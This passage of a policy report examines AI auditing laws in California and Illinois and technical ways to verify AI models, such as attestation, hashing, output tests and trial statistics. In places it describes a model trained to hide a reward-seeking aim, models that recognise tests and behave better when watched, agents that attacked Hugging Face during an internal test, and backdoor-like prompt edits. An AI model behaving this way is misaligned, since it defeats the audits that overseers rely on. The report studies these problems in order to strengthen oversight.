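The first, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of an AI company's compliance with state law. The rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bar auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. For 12 months, auditors also may not assign a former employee of the company to audit something that person was responsible for there.

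Auditors covered by AB 1405 must also list in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. Two of FedRAMP's assessors reportedly admitted such gaps only in private. The AB 1405 report goes to the audited company, though, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the estimate still holds and 50 auditors register, each might have to pay $100,000 or more a year. A small non-profit might not be able to afford this, though a large accounting firm easily could.

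The second law, SB 813, lets the state give some auditors the higher status of *independent verification organisation*. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. It must also write procedures for withdrawing the status, for example from an auditor that misrepresents its findings or has lapses in cybersecurity.

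In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The claim is fair if it refers to approving auditors. But SB 813 explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and Illinois had required audits two months earlier.

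### A proposal for deeper audits

Neither state describes in detail what a good audit of an AI developer would involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) had proposed a much more demanding model, in which auditors with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Comparing developers with best practice would help when their frameworks are vague, because a company could no longer pass an audit by keeping a weak promise.

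The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model on purpose, such as for cyberattacks
- models behaving in ways nobody intended
- thieves stealing a model or its users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Much of the last group would fall outside the Illinois Act, whose definition of a catastrophe requires a single large incident.

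Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as concluding that a developer is safe because one of its models passed a test. A company's computers, its staff's decisions and models it never releases can all cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face six months later supports this argument, because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal test.

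The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly apply to one particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on that information and examine more of the company. At the top level, AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

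Suppose an auditor visits the ministry's lock company. At a low level, the auditor might test a lock supplied by the company and accept the company's word that customers receive the same one. At a higher level, the auditor would take locks from the warehouse, read the engineers' records and question the staff. At the highest level, the auditor would also need a way to detect both forged records and any undisclosed warehouse.

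Like the Common Criteria's levels, these levels describe how deep the examination goes, so a buyer would have to read the conclusions as well as the level.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They could examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and records of management decisions, and they could interview staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, or use an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share. Such summaries would need care, because auditors couldn't check them against the originals. The AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face records made mistakes, but people could at least read those records themselves.

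Each audit finding would also state the conditions it depends on, and would expire when any of them stopped being true. For example, a finding that the lock company's updates are safe might hold only while two engineers must approve each update. Slow-changing matters, such as management, would get periodic in-depth reviews. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

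To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial relationships and would standardise their contracts, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. A non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

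The paper describes AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier developers in general. It proposes AAL-2, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. METR's access to Anthropic since October probably goes some way towards AAL-2, but no auditor can yet rule out being deceived by a determined developer.

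The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate developers and could gain work from an audit requirement, so the paper's claims about how urgently the world needs auditors call for some caution. There is less reason to doubt its claims about feasibility, because admitting that the two highest levels are out of reach does not benefit the authors' organisations.

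### What seven other security regimes suggest

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for lessons in industries that have enforced security rules for longer. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed earlier research. Their subject, protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, is narrower than the auditing proposal's.

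They found that successful regimes have a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. They also found more security gaps in regimes where one of these was weak. By this standard, Illinois is weakest on requirements, because each developer largely sets its own, and its low fines limit enforcement. California's SB 53 lacks independent verification.

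RAND then described four options for AI and compared their likely effects:

| Option | Security | Likelihood that developers comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Government authorises developers who want to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its own members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
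| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would create a new institute that could inspect developers, suspend their operations and send its own specialists to try to break into their systems. RAND thought this option had the best chance of stopping attackers backed by a foreign state. The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. The "medium" rating for this option may be too high, considering how FedRAMP came to authorise GCC High.

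RAND doesn't recommend one option for everyone. Mitch and colleagues write that strict government standards may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that a lighter approach may be enough if they think the danger is smaller. This is sensible, but it leaves readers to answer the hardest question, which is how large the danger is. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has yet run any of these regimes for frontier AI and measured the result.

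### Whether private auditors can do the job

The usual argument for private auditors is that governments lack experts and move slowly. The history of SB 813 gives this argument some support. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't possibly have the expertise to set standards for everything from hospitals to power stations. The final law has no commission and directs an existing agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

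Governments that rely on private auditors still need expert officials, because someone has to decide whether an auditor is competent. The FAA's thin oversight of Boeing's representatives shows how that can go wrong. Illinois requires only that an auditor have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety. It has no system for approving auditors in advance, so in practice each developer will be the first to judge its own auditor. But Illinois charges developers for the cost of administering the Act, so its agency should be able to hire some staff.

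The Alliance for Secure AI, supporting the earlier SB 813, said that technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, and that independent experts could update them faster. That is plausible for standards, but audits are slower. Illinois requires one a year, starting in 2028, and models' abilities can change a great deal between audits. An annual audit can still show whether a company keeps its promises, because a company's habits change more slowly than its models, but it will provide little information about the newest model.

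In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology associations described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", without common standards or enough resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that these shortcomings, rather than a lack of interest, were the main reason earlier audit proposals had failed. The groups had a point about standards, but the bill they opposed would have started to organise the profession, and auditors have little reason to invest in standards and staff until someone has to hire them.

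Critics' first worry is auditor shopping, in which a company replaces a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Illinois forbids paying an auditor according to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent crude bribery, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and an auditor who wants to be rehired will know that. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is unclear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

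California's rules would help more, because an auditor that repeatedly approved bad work could lose its registration. But the laws let a company choose and pay its auditor, and accountants count as meeting AB 1405's independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules are well established but were not written for AI models.

Auditors may also come to share the interests of the companies they examine, a problem known as capture. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids this only during the audit. An auditor hoping for a well-paid job at a frontier developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends. Restoring the waiting period would cost the state almost nothing, though it might discourage some engineers from becoming auditors.

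The objection about liability has changed the law most. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill under which a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model before the accident. An injured person could have challenged the presumption with evidence, but might have struggled to get it from the developer. Companies that shopped for a lenient auditor could therefore have bought protection from lawsuits.

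The final law says that an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer can still show the audit to a jury, and the injured person can point out what it missed. The Illinois Act gives developers no more protection than this, since it leaves people's existing rights and remedies unchanged. On this point, the critics' objection applies to an abandoned bill, not to the laws that passed.

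A federal law could replace some of these arrangements. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft bill under which CAISI would license private auditors, receive their findings directly and refer serious matters to the attorney general. Large developers would be audited twice a year and would have to give auditors access to staff and unredacted records. A federal system would partly address a complaint by TechNet, a technology trade association, that states are creating conflicting standards. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with it instead of the state's own, provided that the federal audits are at least roughly as strict.

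## Adapting software verification to AI models

The Illinois law will require audits of AI companies, but it doesn't specify which technical checks the auditors should make. Reviewers of ordinary software usually start with the source code, but an AI model's source code is much less useful to a reviewer.

Suppose the lock company adds an AI assistant to its service. A ministry employee can type "let the plumber into the basement until four", and the assistant works out which doors to open. How it treats a stranger who claims to have forgotten his pass depends on the model's weights, and no line in the assistant's code describes it. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could look up.

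Code review still works for the ordinary software around the model. It can show whether safeguards run on every request and who can change the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can also expose weaknesses that would make other checks unreliable. *PCC* (2024), by the American security firm Trail of Bits, mentions an attack called Sleepy Pickle that swaps a model's weights while the software is loading them.

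### What weights, training records and internal activity can add

Reviewers can experiment with a model's weights, although they can't read them line by line. They can record which parts of the model become active as it processes a request and link some patterns of activity to ideas such as flattery or deception. They can then suppress a pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that suggests how much this access helps. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, pleasing the automated system that graded it, and challenged four teams to discover the aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. This is good evidence for deeper access, but the researchers had planted the aim themselves, and the training data contained documents related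 to it. If an aim arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

Reviewers can learn things from training records that they can't learn from the finished model. Suppose the lock company promises that it has removed the ministry's old door codes from what the assistant learned. Trail of Bits points out that nobody can formally prove such a removal just by questioning the model, so a reviewer has to examine the company's removal procedure. The records also show which behaviour the company rewarded, but they are weaker evidence of what the model learned, because training can have unintended effects.

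Reviewers can also read a model's chain of thought, as METR did at four companies. This is often the quickest way to learn why a model misbehaved, but the text may leave out something that influenced the answer. None of these methods can yet show that a model has no harmful tendencies.

### Identifying the model that someone tested

It is easier to establish whether the ministry's assistant is the version that someone tested. The tester can use hashes, as gambling inspectors do for slot machines. The record would need to cover at least:

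- the weights, in the exact form that the company uses
- the system prompt
- the safeguards, which may include separate models that screen requests and answers
- the software that runs the model, with its settings

The tester calculates a hash of each item, lists the hashes in a file and calculates the hash of that file. The company could publish this final hash without revealing the weights.

The exact form of the weights matters because companies often round them to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that rounding barely affected test scores. One large Llama model scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test before rounding and 77.8 per cent after. But they warn that rounding might affect a model's safety, so the ministry should treat a rounded model as a different version until someone has tested it.

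Checking a model's weights against a hash is in one respect easier than establishing binary equivalence, as Huawei's reviewers tried to do. Testers examine the weights themselves, so nobody has to rebuild them by repeating the training, which would be enormously expensive and would probably produce slightly different results. However, the hash can't confirm how the company trained the model.

The record also goes out of date quickly. If the company edits the system prompt every week, it must pay for a new test each time or agree with the ministry on which edits are harmless. They can't judge this by the length of an edit, because one added sentence could tell the assistant to obey anyone who mentions the minister.

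### Proving which model is running

The ministry can't open a server in the company's data centre as a casino inspector opens a slot machine. Hardware attestation could replace the visit:

1. As the server starts, its processor calculates hashes of the software it loads into a protected area, which the server's operator cannot read or alter.
2. The processor signs the hashes. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
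3. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the tester's record.
4. If they match, it sends its request, encrypted so that only the protected software can read it.

Large models run on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those chips as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips encrypt their connections to the main processor and to one another. Each graphics processor releases the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed the lack of support for several graphics processors at once as the main limitation. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and attesting a system that large is much harder.

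The weights need to be verified separately. According to *Attestation architecture*, a technical guide from the cloud company Tinfoil, a server loads them from disk after it has started, so the main processor doesn't measure them. Tinfoil packages them separately and publishes their hash. A customer who checked only the startup measurements could get a genuine report from a server that was running the wrong model.

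Commercial services have begun to offer such checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Speed is not a serious obstacle. Cai and colleagues found that protection slowed a small model's text output by 15 per cent when the server handled one request, but by only 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once. They think the main barrier is getting companies to adopt the technology.

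A tester could also run the test itself inside the protected area, which would tie the result to a specific model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that does this. The prototype was slow and expensive because it used ordinary processors, and it could handle only a model with rounded weights.

Attestation is most vulnerable to physical tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA didn't claim its protection could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have accepted this weakness in exchange for speed. That compromise is reasonable when a developer and its customers both trust the company that runs the data centre, but much less so when the developer is under suspicion and has the chips in its own building. Attestation is therefore better evidence against mistakes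 and low-effort cheating than against tampering by a determined developer or a state. It also covers only the servers that the ministry contacts, so it can't show which models the developer is running elsewhere.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a service of this kind for its customers. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run itself, it can send the request to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone first checks the server's attestation and sends nothing unless the hashes match a release in a public log. Apple can't remove a release from the log without detection. If it secretly changed the software on a server, phones would stop sending requests to that server, and an annual audit offers no comparable protection.

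Apple also tries to make physical tampering harder. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server and checks the servers again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It publishes the binaries for researchers and offers up to $1 million to anyone who reports certain serious flaws.

The service still requires a lot of trust in Apple. Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. Apple has partly addressed this in a newer version of the service, which runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation for components that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent suppliers, so one dishonest supplier could not fake it alone. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections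 when it announced this version in June 2026.

Outsiders also can't fully check that Apple's binaries match the source code. Apple publishes source code for only some components, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, says that Apple's builds were not fully reproducible. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release's binaries, so phones may trust a release for weeks before researchers can inspect it.

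Most importantly for AI safety, Apple designed the service to protect privacy. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the software on their own computers with "demonstration models". This lets them look for leaks of personal data but provides little evidence about whether the real models give dangerous answers.

### Checking identity from the answers alone

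If a developer doesn't offer attestation, an outsider can try to identify the model by running tests on its answers. Researchers developed these tests to catch cloud companies that sell access to an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one for some requests. A government could use them to check whether the public gets the model that its specialists tested.

The simplest tests are easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues found that a one-sentence system prompt could often make a model claim to be a different one. Software that recognises a model's writing style could distinguish between families of models, but did no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its rounded version. A test that compares the overall pattern of answers with that of a known copy became useless when the rounded version wrote only 20 per cent of the answers.

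*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer method that does better. The auditor sends 200 requests and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest companies use different settings, which can make all the answers slightly more or less predictable, so the auditor corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

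When another model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected an earlier model from the same family writing 10 per cent of the answers. It raised false alarms less than 7 per cent of the time for each of 26 apparently honest services. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents.

The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which describes an earlier method, covers only models with public weights. For most frontier models, only the developer or someone it trusts with a copy could run such a test. API-TAIL also treats a default system prompt as an honest variation, so it would probably miss the added sentence about the minister. A company that recognised the auditor's requests could also use the claimed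 model for those requests alone.

### How much a clean test proves

Even a tester who certainly has the right model can run only a limited number of tests. If the lock assistant refuses all 3,000 of the tester's requests to open a door for someone who isn't allowed in, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If the assistant fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest value of p at which such a lucky run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

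(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. In a million similar requests, that still allows up to 1,000 wrongly opened doors.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
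|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A computer can run millions of short exchanges, but long tests are expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated company network. If a model failed at all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The exact formula is better than 3/n for so few trials.)

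The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, in which case the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

Another assumption is that users behave like testers. Suppose the assistant fails in half of all long conversations and never in short ones. If only three of the 3,000 test conversations are long, the tester has a one in eight chance of seeing no failure. If one in 20 of the ministry's conversations is long, the assistant will fail in about 25,000 of every million conversations. Attackers are a worse problem, because they search for the rare wording that makes the assistant fail and then reuse it.

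The model must also behave the same way during tests as in normal use, which Volkswagen's cars did not. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some frontier models can recognise tests, sometimes mention this in their reasoning and may behave better as a result. Suppose the lock assistant recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic tasks and monitoring the model after release, but they can't be sure how many tests it still recognises.

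### Weight escrow, review rooms and resident centres

Putting a model's weights in escrow could preserve evidence after an accident. Investigators could query the deposited copy even if the developer had shut the model down, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could also use the copy as the reference needed for a test like API-TAIL. The escrow agent can check the deposit by comparing its hash with the running model's, but the deposit must also include the system prompt, safeguards and software.

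Theft is a bigger danger for weights than for source code. Someone who steals the weights gets a nearly finished product and can leave out the safeguards. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The agent should therefore hold only an encrypted copy. The developer, the agent and the government could each hold part of the key. Any two parts would open the copy, so nobody could open it alone and the developer couldn't block an investigation. Storage would cost little, but protecting the copy from foreign intelligence services would be expensive.

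Secure review rooms suit written evidence, such as training records and incident reports. Reviewers examining the weights also need enough computing power to run the model many times, and permission to use their own tools. Developers would have to supply costly equipment or schedule the reviews around their own work.

Reviewers can sometimes send a program to run on the developer's data instead of visiting in person. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. This method protects the developer's secrets and lets the government hide its test questions so that the developer can't prepare for them. It works best when reviewers know in advance what to ask, which the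 Hugging Face investigators did not.

A resident centre like Huawei's in Banbury would give reviewers time to learn how a developer works. A centre of similar size, with 40 AI specialists at an assumed $400,000 each a year, would cost $16 million a year before any computing. That is more than FedRAMP's whole budget, but small compared with what developers spend on frontier models. The developer could pay for the centre while the government directed its work, as in Banbury.

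Recruiting staff would be harder than funding them. AI developers compete for the same specialists, and security vetting can take months, long enough for a developer to release another model. One centre for all developers would need fewer people and could compare companies, but a single spy there could steal secrets from every developer.

### Verification between states

Governments may also want to check one another's promises, such as a promise not to train certain kinds of models. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assessed whether countries could verify several possible agreements:

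| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
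| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Some proposals for verifying AI agreements between countries concentrate on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. In one scheme for two countries, the first runs its computations on hardware that records hashes of them. It later takes the original data to a neutral data centre, which both countries oversee. Computers there use the hashes to confirm that the data is genuine, run the second country's tests on it and release only the results. The second country learns whether the first has kept the agreement, but not what else it was doing.

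The researchers are fairly confident about data centres, even on the pessimistic assumptions that countries could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses. But nobody has installed the recording hardware or built the neutral data centre, so "a few years" is an untested engineering estimate. The researchers cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. New ways to verify missiles helped make that treaty possible, but a missile is much harder to copy and hide than a model.

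*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using existing hardware attestation in the meantime. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that it might not withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. It is also hard to update. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, if one of the chips' built-in cryptographic methods becomes obsolete, someone has to replace the hardware, which could cause problems while a treaty is in force.

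The most serious objection is that recording hardware can't reveal chips a country has hidden. Satellite images and intelligence can help find large data centres and their power supplies, but a hidden programme would be harder to spot if many small sites can do the same work. Governments would also have to let foreigners help secure some of their most sensitive computers. They might accept this for civilian data centres, but probably not for weapons.

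### One safety claim and the evidence for it

Suppose the lock company tells the ministry: "The assistant we run for you will open a door for someone who isn't on the access list in no more than one in 10,000 such requests." Each method could supply some of the evidence:

| Method | Evidence it could supply | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Safeguards run on every request | How the model decides |
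| Weights and internal activity | Signs that certain phrases make the model obey | Tendencies that nobody thought to look for |
| Training records | What behaviour the company rewarded | What the model learned by accident |
| Hashes and attestation | The ministry is using the tested version | Whether that version is safe |
| Tests of outputs | The company isn't often using a different model | Changes to the system prompt |
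| 30,000 clean trials | The claimed rate, with 95% confidence | Unusual users, attackers and test recognition |
| Weight escrow | Investigators can question the same model after a break-in | Whether a break-in will happen |
| Review room | Records of past failures | Records that the company didn't provide |
| Resident centre | Whether staff test each update properly | Faults that the reviewers miss |
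| Signed statement | Grounds for punishing a deliberate lie | Mistakes the company doesn't know about |

The company could make the claim much easier to verify by adding a short conventional program that checks every command against the access list before a door opens. A reviewer could read that program in an afternoon, and the claim would no longer depend on the model's judgement. NASA and Barr favoured a brake override in Toyota's cars for much the same reason.

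This works only when an exact rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones. If the ministry also used the assistant to answer chemistry questions, no short program could reliably identify the answers that would help a poisoner.
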